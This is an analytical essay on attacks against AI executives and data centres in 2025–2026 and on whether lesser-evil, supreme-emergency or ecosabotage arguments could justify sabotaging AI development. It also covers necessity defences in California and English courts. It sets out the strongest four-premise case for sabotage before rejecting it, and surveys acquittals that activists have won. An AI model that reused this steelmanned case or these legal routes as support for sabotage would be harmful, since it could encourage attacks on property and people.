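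The two sides therefore disagree about both his intent and his state of mind. A long journey, a second target and a written threat would all be evidence of planning, if prosecutors can prove them. But planning does not rule out mental illness, and a person in a psychotic state can act on a belief taken from a real public debate.

By July, Ward was describing his condition at the time as acute psychosis. The court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants in California to receive treatment instead of going to trial, but the defence was not yet asking for it. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial. In late October, Exame still described him as accused and reported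 that he had pleaded not guilty.

Some early coverage overstated the government's certainty that the attack was terrorism. The Associated Press quoted the US Attorney, Craig Missakian, as saying that the authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". Fox News printed his full sentence, which said they would do so if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. No terrorism charges have been reported so far.

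It is also unclear whether the suspect had help. According to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), police were trying in June to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout, and they suspected she might be a co-conspirator. The call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy. PauseAI says the suspect had no role in the organisation. He had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

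### Mesa and Amsterdam

The next serious American case may have nothing to do with AI. Prosecutors allege that on 21 June 2026 a 23-year-old man broke into an electricity substation in Mesa, Arizona, that serves data centres, and planted an explosive device. He suffered burns and called the emergency services. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) puts the damage at $150,000, and Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) puts it at $148,000. In October a grand jury indicted him on five felony charges, including arson, burglary and weapons misconduct. He is in custody on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to start on 10 March 2027.

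KJZZ reports no motive. The substation's customers don't establish one, because people attack electricity grids for many reasons, and a burglar or vandal may not know whom a substation supplies. Until evidence of a motive emerges, this is an alleged attack on infrastructure that data centres use.

The motive is clearer in Amsterdam, where a coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centres demonstrated in November 2026 against the use of fossil fuels to power data centres. The authorities had expected a peaceful protest, but some of the protesters broke into the building site of a Microsoft data centre, damaged the building, and climbed a crane and the roof, according to CNews' *Арестованы почти 200 человек, в знак протеста прорвавшихся на площадку ЦОДа Microsoft* (2026). It is hard to say how many people took part in the damage. Police seized tools and items that they suspected came from the site.

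*Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, from Tom's Hardware, implies more arrests than the 150 to 200 that CNews attributes to the same outlet. Police made the arrests for entering the site illegally, so the total may include people who broke nothing. The coalition's aims are moderate. It says it does not oppose progress or want existing data centres to close, and it asks governments to suspend large-scale construction until they have stricter rules.

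Other incidents linked to opposition to AI include the acid-filled balloons thrown at an Amsterdam building site and the vandalism of Mila in Montréal, both mentioned earlier.

Arrests are an even worse guide to violence in the United States. Police there had arrested at least 37 people at data-centre protests by early August 2026 (Morales, 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far*). Most had acted peacefully and broken what the article calls "petty rules". As a measure of anti-AI extremism, a count of arrests would include mostly ordinary protesters and omit the person who shot at Gibson's door.

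### What motivated the attacks

The main cases fall into at least five groups by motive. The San Francisco and Mesa entries are based on accusations that no court has tested.

| Apparent motive | Incident | Reported harm | Responsibility and legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchism | Meudon, November 2025 | Fire at a data-centre building site | Claimed by an anarchist cell |
| Anarchism | Berlin, 3 January 2026 | 45,000 households without power, most for about four days | Claimed by the Volcano Group; no members identified as of January 2026 |
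| Anarchism | Pisa, 7 April 2026 | Incendiary attack on a university building site | Claimed by an anarchist cell |
| Local anger about a data centre | Indianapolis, 6 April 2026 | 13 shots at a councillor's door; no deaths | No known arrest as of October 2026 |
| Fear of extinction | San Francisco, 10 April 2026 | Gate set on fire; no injuries | Not-guilty pleas; preliminary hearing set for 19 August 2026 |
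| Climate and energy | Amsterdam, November 2026 | Damage to a data-centre building site | 150 to 200 arrests |
| Unknown | Mesa, 21 June 2026 | About $150,000 of damage; suspect burned | Five felony charges; trial due in March 2027 |

Only one of these attacks has any reported connection with the fear that AI will cause human extinction, although much of the public argument about radicalisation concerns people who hold that fear. The defence in that case blames a mental health crisis. The anarchists' complaints are about war, surveillance and energy use. A pause in frontier AI would satisfy PauseAI, but the Volcano Group would still object to the power grid, the car industry and the police.

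Seven incidents are too few to show that fear of extinction from AI is harmless. Anarchists have set most of the fires, but they targeted property, whereas the one case tied to fear of extinction involves an alleged attempt to kill. One possible reason is that someone trying to stop a particular project may see its leader as the obstacle, while opponents of industrial society have no single person to blame. This is only a guess, since it rests on one suspect, who may have been psychotic.

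Local disputes over data centres deserve at least as much attention. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (May 2026) found that some of the most threatening language about AI arose around local decisions to build them. Councillors who vote on such projects are easier to reach than the head of OpenAI and usually have much less protection. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cautions that no court had established the allegations in the April attacks. It also suggests that the people behind the attacks do not fit the ideological categories terrorism researchers normally use.

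The table excludes two matters that often come up in discussions of anti-AI violence. One is a second incident at Altman's home in April 2026, whose connection with opposition to AI is unproven. The other is a series of killings associated with the so-called Zizians, a small group that grew out of the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, where fear of an AI catastrophe is common. The people killed in January 2025 were a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, neither of whom worked on AI. The group's members shared a fear of AI catastrophe with many AI safety researchers, but that does not show that this fear motivated the killings.

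### Why the counts differ

In October 2026, the think tank CSIS published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), an analysis of anti-AI violence. According to Exame, the analysis found two attacks in the United States that met its definition of terrorism: the Indianapolis shooting and the firebombing of Altman's home. Neither killed anyone, and the analysis found no link between the attackers.

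Even a count of two depends on assumptions about what the attackers wanted. To count an attack, CSIS requires an intent to kill and a political aim pursued by intimidating or coercing a wider public. Nobody has identified the Indianapolis attacker, so researchers must infer the intent from the shots and the note. If a court accepted that the Altman attack was only a property crime, CSIS would arguably have to remove it from the count.

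Lubrano's category is much broader and includes attacks on property and on technologies other than AI. He gives figures for particular networks but no overall total, because nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism. Existing databases tend to file such attacks under "left-wing", "anarchist", "radical environmentalist" or "right-wing". The Berlin blackout could reasonably go under any of the first three, and a researcher searching for attacks motivated by hostility to technology might miss it. Lubrano wants researchers to recode old records.

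Europol, the EU's police agency, attributed to left-wing and anarchist extremists 46 per cent of completed, foiled and failed terrorist attacks in 2023, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025. Most of these attacks damaged property, and they seldom hurt anyone. The percentages do not show how many of the attackers were angry about technology, and the changes from year to year could have causes unrelated to technology.

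*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, linked only 35 incidents, or 48 per cent of its total, to an extremist ideology or to subcultures that celebrate violence for its own sake. In about half of the cases, the motive was unknown or unclear. If the Mesa case is never publicly explained, it will probably be put in a similar category.

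Recoding could also overcount anti-technology attacks. Someone who burns a Tesla may hate Musk's politics, and someone who attacks a data centre may object to its diesel generators. A database that labelled every attack on a technology company "anti-technology" would count both people as opponents of technology, whatever their motives. Researchers could avoid this by recording the target and each stated motive separately, and by marking motives they have only inferred.

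Nobody can say how fast anti-technology violence is growing, because there is no reliable count for earlier years. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) treats the data-centre attacks and the Altman firebombing as part of a trend that could escalate further. This concern is reasonable because two attacks on American homes within five days were unusual and others may copy them. But attacks on people who work in technology go back at least a decade before ChatGPT. Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, a Latin American network hostile to civilisation, killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 and claimed 48 attacks before its activity subsided. The Informal Anarchist Federation wounded the head of an Italian nuclear engineering company in 2012.

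## Does the lesser-evil argument for sabotage hold?

The weakest part of the lesser-evil argument for sabotaging frontier AI is the claim that sabotage would make a catastrophe less likely. If it would not, the scale of the catastrophe cannot justify it. Opponents of things AI already does, such as surveillance, can more plausibly claim that damaging one site prevents some harm, but that harm is much smaller than a catastrophe.

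### The argument at its strongest

A careful defender of sabotage might set out four premises:

1. Frontier AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe if development continues on its present course.
2. Sabotage would make that catastrophe less likely, by delaying dangerous projects until people learn to control such systems or agree not to build them.
3. Lawful means, such as lobbying and marches, will not work in time.
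4. The harm that sabotage does, mostly to the property of rich companies, is far smaller than the harm it would prevent.

If all four premises are true, sabotage looks like the lesser evil. After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Transformer described a cruder version of the argument, in which a radicalised young man might see burning down an executive's house as the lesser of two evils if it saved the human race. The four-premise version is harder to dismiss because it concerns property and makes a definite claim about results.

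### What a lesser evil requires

Philosophers often introduce the idea with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Most think she may divert it. Jonathan Parry and Helen Frowe explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) that the workman keeps his right not to be killed, so a small net benefit is not enough and there must be a "substantial disparity" between the harm done and the good achieved. Many people also think whoever causes such harm owes compensation for it, which an anonymous saboteur is unlikely to pay.

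The harm prevented must exceed the harm done by a margin that depends on which rights the act infringes. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022) suggest for illustration that saving three lives might justify diverting the trolley towards a workman, while pushing a man in front of it might require saving 100. Pushing him is worse because his death is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the workman's death is a side effect. Property rights are weaker than the right not to be killed, so a saboteur who damages only equipment has much less to justify. An attack meant to frighten other executives resembles the push, since it is meant to change their behaviour through the victim's suffering. So does a blackout meant to pressure a government by leaving its citizens in the cold.

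Harm to bystanders is especially hard to justify. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan considers someone who can save himself from an attacker only by an act that will also kill a passer-by. The passer-by has done nothing to lose his rights, so the act would be justified only if it prevented a substantially greater harm than his death. One death is not substantially worse than another, so McMahan concludes that killing the passer-by would be disproportionate.

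The act must also be necessary, meaning that no less harmful act would avert the threat, and it must have some prospect of success. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, cites Suzanne Uniacke's view that people can justify force as self-defence only if they believe it could at least partly fend off the threat.

Frowe has also argued that people who have a lesser-evil justification must almost always act on it. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer disagree. They say the reasons on each side often balance only roughly, so a small change need not settle the matter, just as a slightly higher salary would not settle the choice for someone torn between careers in law and philosophy. In their illustration, the bystander may choose whether to divert the trolley if doing so would save between three and 15 people, but she must divert it if that would save more. This disagreement makes little difference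 to the case for sabotage, because both sides accept that people have a duty to act when enough lives are at stake, at least if acting does not require too great a sacrifice from them. Someone who believes that sabotage would probably save eight billion people cannot easily treat it as optional.

### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer makes the best-known case for breaking even the gravest moral rules in desperate circumstances. He argues that a state in a "supreme emergency" may deliberately attack civilians. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists his conditions: the state is the victim of aggression, it is about to lose the war, and defeat would be catastrophic, with extreme and widespread violations of basic human rights.

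Walzer's argument requires the disaster to be close as well as terrible. An opponent of AI might think it applies even more strongly to extinction, which would be worse than any military defeat, but forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive differ by decades, and many people doubt that it will arrive at all. Walzer was also writing about states, and he condemned terrorism by smaller groups. In *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, Lund (2011) reports that critics call this inconsistent, but he defends the exemption for states as tightly limited and emphasises the value Walzer places on political communities. If the critics are right, denying the exemption to states as well would remove the inconsistency, but it would not help a saboteur.

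Other philosophers have tried to tighten the test. Igor Primoratz, on an LSE blog in 2013, called Walzer's version "vague and too permissive". He would consider terrorism only when a whole people faces imminent extermination or ethnic cleansing and there is good reason to believe that terrorism would help. Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, allows that an emergency could justify terrorism against innocent people, but only if it is proportionate, a last resort, and publicly declared by those who use it.

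These writers discuss the deliberate killing of innocents. Wrecking an empty building is far less serious and should not have to pass so strict a test. But a saboteur who cites a future emergency as justification still has to explain why the act is necessary now and how it would help.

### Is catastrophe likely enough?

The lesser-evil argument could hold even if extinction is improbable. If an act of sabotage were certain to remove even a 5% risk of extinction, most people would consider a burned-out data centre a small harm by comparison. The argument does depend on the risk being serious, and many well-informed people believe it is.

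People with the opposite forecast can use the same reasoning, so a rule that lets people attack others because of a sufficiently alarming forecast would protect neither side. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI could well kill everyone, describes supporters of faster AI development who have threatened its critics. They argue that AI can cure disease, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. Jeremy Waldron raises a similar problem for Walzer in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, where he considers whether one's enemies could also invoke the exemption.

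Sincere people can also be mistaken. Parry and Frowe describe a homeowner who has heard that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. When the murderer's innocent twin knocks on her door to ask for a phone, she reasonably mistakes him for the murderer and aims a shotgun at him, but he has done nothing to forfeit his rights. Some philosophers think he would even be permitted to kill her in self-defence, though she is not to blame. Similarly, if AI turns out not to threaten human survival, a saboteur will have wronged the owners of the property he damaged and anyone else he harmed, however good his evidence seemed.

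Greater pessimism does not always strengthen the case for sabotage. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain unless every country stops has little to gain from delaying one company. Someone who thinks the outcome is still open has more reason to value a delay, but also has more to lose if sabotage ruins the chances of regulation.

### Would sabotage reduce the risk?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written after the April attack, that unlawful violence could not prevent extinction from AI. He says a superintelligence built in another country would be just as deadly, so only a ban that works everywhere would help. If one AI company collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have used. Yudkowsky thinks Google would replace the head of Google DeepMind if he decided to shut the laboratory down. Other researchers would discover what a missing colleague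 might have found, perhaps a few months later.

Yudkowsky contrasts partly stopping AI research with campaigns in which partial success helps, such as closing one coal-fired power station, which leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the air. If 5% of AI research stopped, he argues, everyone would still die, only slightly later. The delay would also be shorter than 5%, because the pace of research is not proportional to the number of people doing it.

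Yudkowsky compares a violent opponent of AI to a parent who kills puppies because a child has cancer. Killing the puppies will not cure the child, however certain the diagnosis or desperate the parent. Some readers of the essay objected that the comparison is unfair, since puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while an AI executive has some influence on AI. Another pointed out that "doesn't help at all" and "helps less than nonviolence" are different claims. These objections are sound. A delay of a few months could have some value if people used it to improve safety or agree on a law. Yudkowsky's points about replacement show that the chance of a useful delay is probably small, but not that it is zero.

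A small chance of success still has to be weighed against the chance of making things worse. Suppose an act of sabotage has a 1% chance of causing a delay that would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose it also has a 20% chance of discrediting a campaign for regulation that would have cut the risk by half a percentage point. The expected loss is 0.20 × 0.005, or 1 in 1,000. The loss is ten times the gain, so under these assumptions the sabotage makes extinction more likely.

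Higher stakes do not change this result, because they multiply the expected gain and the expected loss equally. With eight billion lives at risk, the expected gain is 800,000 lives and the expected loss is eight million. Counting a trillion future people as well would raise the gain to more than 100 million and the loss to more than a billion, which is still ten times larger. High stakes do make the direct damage, such as a burned building, look trivial by comparison, but they are not evidence of whether sabotage raises or lowers the risk.

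These numbers are invented, and a defender of sabotage could propose others. If nothing else changed, sabotage would begin to reduce the risk if its chance of causing a useful delay rose above 10%, or if its chance of discrediting regulation fell below 2%. Sabotage might also help regulation by drawing attention to the danger. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared unlawful violence to a hunger strike, which shows that people are serious. But a hunger striker harms himself, and another reader noted that a firebomb can also make people think the whole movement is violently insane. The evidence on public reactions to radical tactics is mixed. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but someone who proposes to damage other people's property needs more than hope to justify assuming favourable ones.

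### Are lawful means too slow?

Opponents of AI have some reason to be impatient. Politicians have reversed or weakened several of the movement's early gains, and a treaty covering every country that could build a superintelligence might take decades. But lawful campaigning has had successes, such as the Senate vote against a ban on state AI regulation, and even the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed slowing down.

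Yudkowsky's preferred precedent is nuclear weapons. People in 1945 who feared that every country would acquire the bomb did not attack the owners of uranium mines, because that would not have removed the incentive to build the bomb. They built a coalition and eventually an international system that greatly slowed its spread. Some readers replied that this happened only after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis. This is a problem for anyone who relies on lawful means, since a campaign against extinction cannot wait for a demonstration of the danger. But it does not show that sabotage would bring about an agreement any sooner.

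A better version of the argument treats sabotage as a way to buy time for lawmakers. The saboteur then depends on those lawmakers' goodwill, as do the people lobbying them. The attack on Altman's home coincided with Holly Elmore's lobbying trip to Washington. She told Goldman that the visit was "democratic change through democratic means", but that she had to keep breaking off to answer questions about the attack and felt "smeared" by the supposed connection. Her experience shows how one person's violence can take up the time of campaigners who had nothing to do with it, though not that the attack changed any votes.

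Sabotage would also have to keep working. Owners repair damage and hire guards, so a single fire is unlikely to hold back an industry for the years a treaty might require. A campaign lasting years would do far more harm than one act, and every attack would risk hurting somebody.

### Is the harm far smaller?

Damage to a company's equipment is trivial compared with human extinction. But people planning an attack usually have to estimate its harm in advance and may badly misjudge it, as the Volcano Group admitted after the Berlin blackout. The households that lost power were bystanders, and harming them needed its own justification.

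A defender of sabotage may reply that the companies are not innocent. Parry and Frowe distinguish lesser-evil justifications from liability justifications, which apply when a person has no right against the force needed to stop him. On one influential view, people can become liable simply by choosing a risky activity. A careful driver whose car goes out of control would be liable to defensive harm because she knew that driving is dangerous. If that is right, a company that knowingly risks human extinction might have little cause to complain if someone disables its machines. Many philosophers deny that the driver is liable, however, and a company's cleaners and neighbours have done much less than she has to create a danger.

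Even if an AI company were liable to defensive harm, that would not be enough to justify sabotage, because defensive harm has to protect someone. If a competitor takes over the work, the damage only punishes the first company. Attacks on people need a far stronger justification than damage to machines, and they are no more likely to succeed if others can do the victims' jobs.

The anarchists who burned a data-centre site at Meudon objected instead to surveillance and war, which do not require a superintelligence. An attack on equipment used for surveillance might reduce surveillance for a while even if AI research continued. Sabotage with this aim is more likely to succeed, but the saboteur can no longer appeal to the survival of humanity. He has to show that a temporary reduction in surveillance substantially outweighs the damage and the risk to bystanders, and that a court case or a public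 campaign could not have achieved the same. Some acts might pass that test, but a defender would have to argue for each one separately, from facts about what the equipment does and who depends on it.

### Why good intentions make the problem worse

Even if some sabotage were justified, each potential saboteur would have to judge which acts qualify. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this is dangerous when many people can act alone. Suppose several people independently estimate an act's overall benefit, and each will go ahead if their own estimate is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. Because one person is enough to carry out the act, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

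In their model, each person's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the act is good. With ten people, the chance that all of them correctly hold back is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18%, which leaves about an 82% chance that at least one goes ahead with the harmful act. Even if each person had only a 2% chance of making the mistake, at least one of 200 people would go ahead about 98% of the time.

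In this model, the group is biased towards acting even though no member is selfish and no member's estimate leans that way. In a better-informed and more cautious movement, fewer members would wrongly judge that they should act, but as the movement grew, more people would be able to act alone. One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not.

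"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that people who could each take the same action alone hold back more than their own judgment suggests. Each person can ask what it would mean to be the only one who thinks the act is a good idea. If everyone else with similar evidence has refused, that is a reason to suspect a mistake. In one version of the paper's model, a sole decision-maker needs only to estimate the act's value at zero, but each of two people should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. People can also follow the law or a majority vote while continuing to disagree with it, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since the decision would no longer automatically fall to the most optimistic.

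A would-be saboteur could fairly object that some people hold back only because they fear prison, which makes their restraint weak evidence that sabotage wouldn't help. Stronger evidence comes from the people most worried about extinction, who have more reason than most to get this right, and many of whom have argued at length that violence would harm their cause.

The more serious objection is that lone dissenters have often been right, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to defend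 acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the curse is not a flaw of all collective action, since agents who know that they may be wrong can allow for it, as Bostrom and colleagues also say. The curse is therefore a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that acting alone is always wrong. Ellsberg's leak also gave other people information on which to base their own decisions, whereas sabotage takes a decision away from them.

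The unilateralist's curse applies to AI companies as well. If ten laboratories could build a dangerous system and nine refuse, the most optimistic one may still build it. Bostrom and colleagues count spoiling a project alone as the same problem in reverse, although a saboteur could say that he is only stopping somebody else's reckless unilateral act. An industry in which the most optimistic developers build and the most pessimistic critics sabotage their work would suffer from both problems. A binding law could restrain developers and saboteurs alike. National laws might not be enough, as Bostrom and colleagues recognise, because development could then go ahead in the most permissive country.

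### The case for ecosabotage

Philosophers have defended some acts of sabotage to protect the environment, and their arguments are the closest precedent for the case for sabotaging AI development. Michael Martin argued in 1990 that ecosabotage is not civil disobedience as usually defined, but that the benefits of some acts could in principle outweigh the harm. He added that Dave Foreman, a founder of Earth First!, had not fully justified its use in particular cases. Thomas Young defended ecosabotage in similar terms in 2001, against critics who thought it could be ruled out altogether.

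Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), arguing that the principles usually offered as reasons to obey the law, such as fairness and the duty to support justice, can also require people to resist injustice. She thinks resistance may sometimes be "uncivil", which includes covert acts and some destruction of property, as long as it respects other people's basic interests. Her argument is a reply to the view that secrecy or law-breaking is enough to make an act wrong.

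Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) makes the best-known recent case for sabotage. Malm argues that decades of peaceful climate campaigning failed to stop new investment in fossil fuels, and that successful movements such as the suffragettes were much less peaceful than their admirers now remember. He accepts that destroying property is a form of violence but considers it far less serious than hurting people, which he opposes. He wants sabotage to make fossil-fuel investments riskier and to push governments into banning them.

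These writers show that condemning all sabotage is hard to defend. Someone who would approve of breaking a car window to save a child already accepts that preventing harm can matter more than property. If an act were certain to prevent extinction and damaged only a machine, it would be strange to forbid it out of respect for the owner.

Their arguments are less convincing when applied to extinction from AI. Burning fossil fuels is already warming the planet, and every tonne of carbon dioxide left in the ground helps a little. A saboteur of AI is trying to prevent an event that has not happened, and delaying AI may not make that event less likely. Delmas's argument is also easier to apply to an existing injustice than to a forecast. Malm's hope that sabotage will push governments to act depends on how the public and politicians respond. A government that would have to negotiate with foreign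 rivals may find it easier to arrest the saboteurs. Martin's complaint about Foreman also applies, since nobody has shown in a concrete case that sabotaging AI development would make extinction less likely.

### Rules for people who may be wrong

Yudkowsky rejects violence partly for reasons that don't depend on whether it would work. In an older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he argued that people should keep certain moral rules even when breaking them seems best. Humans evolved to seek power and to sincerely believe they are doing so for everyone's good, so a person who concludes "I must break this rule for the greater good" should suspect the reasoning that led there. Someone who drops a rule whenever the stakes seem high enough never really held it, so the rule becomes more useful as the temptation to break it grows.

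He adds in his 2026 essay that people need to be able to predict where force might come from. Someone who lives under a functioning legal system, even an unjust one, can usually learn its rules and avoid punishment by following them. Nobody can protect themselves this way from an unknown number of strangers who each act on a private forecast. He hopes Altman will never have to fear any force except a government's, used under a law that applies to everyone.

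Some readers found Yudkowsky's emphasis on effectiveness unsettling. If the main objection to terrorism is that it would fail, they asked, would he support it if it succeeded? According to one of them, he said no and linked to the older essay. Mowshowitz writes that violence is ineffective and that "it would be immoral even if it were effective". He says people dwell on its ineffectiveness because almost everyone in the debate agrees that it is immoral. That seems fair, though the moral objection may not persuade someone who has decided that survival outweighs morality. Such a person can still be persuaded that violence would make survival less likely.

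Other prominent opponents of AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation have no place in the debate, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, wrote that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones". The invented numbers above illustrate the same point.

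Mowshowitz collected posts in which some supporters of faster AI development tell people who fear extinction that they must be cowards or liars if they will not use violence. The taunt has some force against anyone who accepts all four premises, since it would be hard to refuse an act that would probably save humanity, but it has no force against someone who believes in the danger and doubts that violence would avert it. Yudkowsky adds that supporters of faster development would not encourage violence if they expected it to hurt their side, so the taunts are evidence that it would help them. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because some of the people posting may just have wanted to mock what they saw as an inconsistency.

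The authorities attribute a document they found to the man accused of the attack, who has pleaded not guilty. Fortune quotes a passage in which the writer says that, because he is urging others to kill, he must "lead by example" to show that he is "fully sincere". This explains why he would want to prove his sincerity, but a lesser-evil justification requires a reason to think that the act would save anyone.

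Readers of both essays brought up revolutions and rebellions that many people now admire, and a rule against private violence with no exceptions would have forbidden them. A narrower rule could forbid private attacks based on forecasts wherever people can still campaign, vote and go to court. It would not apply to those rebels, but it would still cover every attack on AI in Europe and the United States described so far. It might occasionally prevent an act that would have done some good, but people tempted to break it are poorly placed to recognise those occasions, because the fear that makes an exception seem necessary also distorts their estimate of whether the act would work.

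## Who may act on a lesser-evil claim?

Judges in Britain and the United States have mostly refused to let private people break the law to prevent a harm that a government could stop. Juries have sometimes acquitted saboteurs anyway, but those verdicts set no precedent. Some writers who reject private sabotage of AI still want governments to be ready to destroy data centres. They argue that a government acts with public authority, gives fair warning and answers for what it does. This argument fits a government enforcing its own laws, but it fits poorly when a government bombs or hacks a rival.

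### What the necessity defence requires

The textbook case of necessity is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The harm is imminent, the hiker has no lawful alternative, breaking in will avert the harm, and a broken lock matters much less than a life. American courts usually look for all four features.

Californian courts, which deal with most of Stop AI's cases, divide the test into six parts. Under the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Hsiung* (2026), defendants must show that they acted to prevent a significant evil, had no adequate alternative and did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided. They must also have believed in good faith that the act was necessary, had objectively reasonable grounds for that belief and not substantially contributed to the emergency. The defendant bears the burden of proof. According to Justia's *CALCRIM No. 3403.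 Necessity*, which reproduces California's standard jury instruction, there must be enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the defence more likely than not. Without that evidence, the judge can keep the defence from the jury.

Someone who blocks or damages an AI company's premises can probably meet the proportionality requirement. The other requirements are much harder to meet, because doubts about timing, lawful alternatives and results weaken the legal case for sabotage as well as the moral one.

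Courts generally treat a lawful method as an alternative even if it has not worked so far, though defendants often argue that lawful means do not work in practice. Richmondside reported that one protester, on trial for blocking a San Francisco Bay Area bridge over the war in Gaza, testified that the executive, the legislature and civil society had all failed, and that "there were no avenues left".

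Wayne Hsiung's case shows how strict the test is. Hsiung co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, a group that removes animals from farms. After investigating an egg farm for about two years and failing to get the district attorney or sheriff to act, he led several hundred activists there in 2018. He carried a law professor's written opinion that they were acting lawfully. The court accepted that preventing animal cruelty is public policy in California. It still ruled the defence unavailable, because Hsiung was not responding to an imminent emergency and had planned the action, as almost every blockade or act of sabotage requires.

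An opponent of AI would have a weaker necessity defence than Hsiung, because training a frontier model is legal, whereas cruelty to animals is a crime in California. The court explained that necessity cannot override a choice the legislature has already made. It cited the case of a person who kept dozens of cats to save them from being put down, where the defence failed because state law permits the euthanasia of cats.

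### Acquittals and precedents in England

The 1996 Hawk jet case is probably the most famous acquittal for sabotage in Britain. Three women broke into a British Aerospace site in Lancashire and damaged a military aircraft that the company was about to send to Indonesia, whose army was occupying East Timor. They and a fourth woman, who had helped plan the action, argued that English law allows reasonable force to prevent a crime, in this case genocide. A Liverpool jury acquitted all four, although the damage came to about £1.5 million. Their causal claim was unusually direct, because the aircraft could not be used to bomb anyone until it was repaired.

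Ten years later, in R v Jones, the House of Lords ruled out much of this argument. The defendants had entered military sites in 2003 to obstruct the invasion of Iraq, and said they were preventing the crime of aggression. The Law Lords held that aggression was a crime in international law but not in English domestic law, so the defendants could not rely on that defence. Lord Hoffmann added that courts must judge private force "in the context of a functioning state", where people can pursue their disputes through courts and elections. Lower courts had to follow the ruling on aggression, but juries could still acquit, and in 2007 a Bristol jury cleared two men who had tried to disable bombers at one of the same bases.

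Six Greenpeace activists won a similar verdict in 2008, after a protest that caused about £30,000 of damage to the chimney of the Kingsnorth coal-fired power station in Kent. They relied on a section of the Criminal Damage Act 1971 that excuses people who damage property to protect other property, if they believe that the other property needs immediate protection and that their methods are reasonable. James Hansen, a leading climate scientist, testified about the damage the station's emissions would cause. The jury accepted the defence, but its verdict did not bind later courts.

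In 2024 the Court of Appeal narrowed a related defence in the same Act, which excuses people who honestly believe that the owner would have consented to the damage if they had known its circumstances. Climate protesters had used it to argue that owners would have consented if they had understood how serious climate change was. The court ruled that the "circumstances" must concern the damage itself and cannot include the importance or urgency of the protesters' cause. A saboteur in England therefore could not use this defence to argue that an AI company's owners would have consented if they had understood the risk of extinction.

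Campaigners often present acquittals as legal victories. In Utah, jurors acquitted activists from Hsiung's group who had taken two piglets from a farm, and the group called the verdict an important step towards a general right to rescue animals. Dorf on Law's *Acquittal, Nullification, and Winning by Losing* (2025) objects that the jurors may have declined to apply the law, a practice known as jury nullification. Such a verdict creates a right only if defendants can count on other juries to do the same. Jurors do not give reasons, so an acquittal may reflect sympathy, doubts about the evidence or acceptance of the defence.

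### American protesters and the valve turners

United States v. Schoon (1991) is the leading American precedent against the necessity defense in protest cases. The defendants occupied a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, and splashed it with fake blood to protest American involvement in El Salvador. The federal appeals court for the western states distinguished direct civil disobedience, which breaks the law being protested, from indirect civil disobedience, which breaks some other law. Sitting at a segregated lunch counter is direct civil disobedience. The Tucson protest was indirect because the defendants did not object to the rules against obstructing a tax office.

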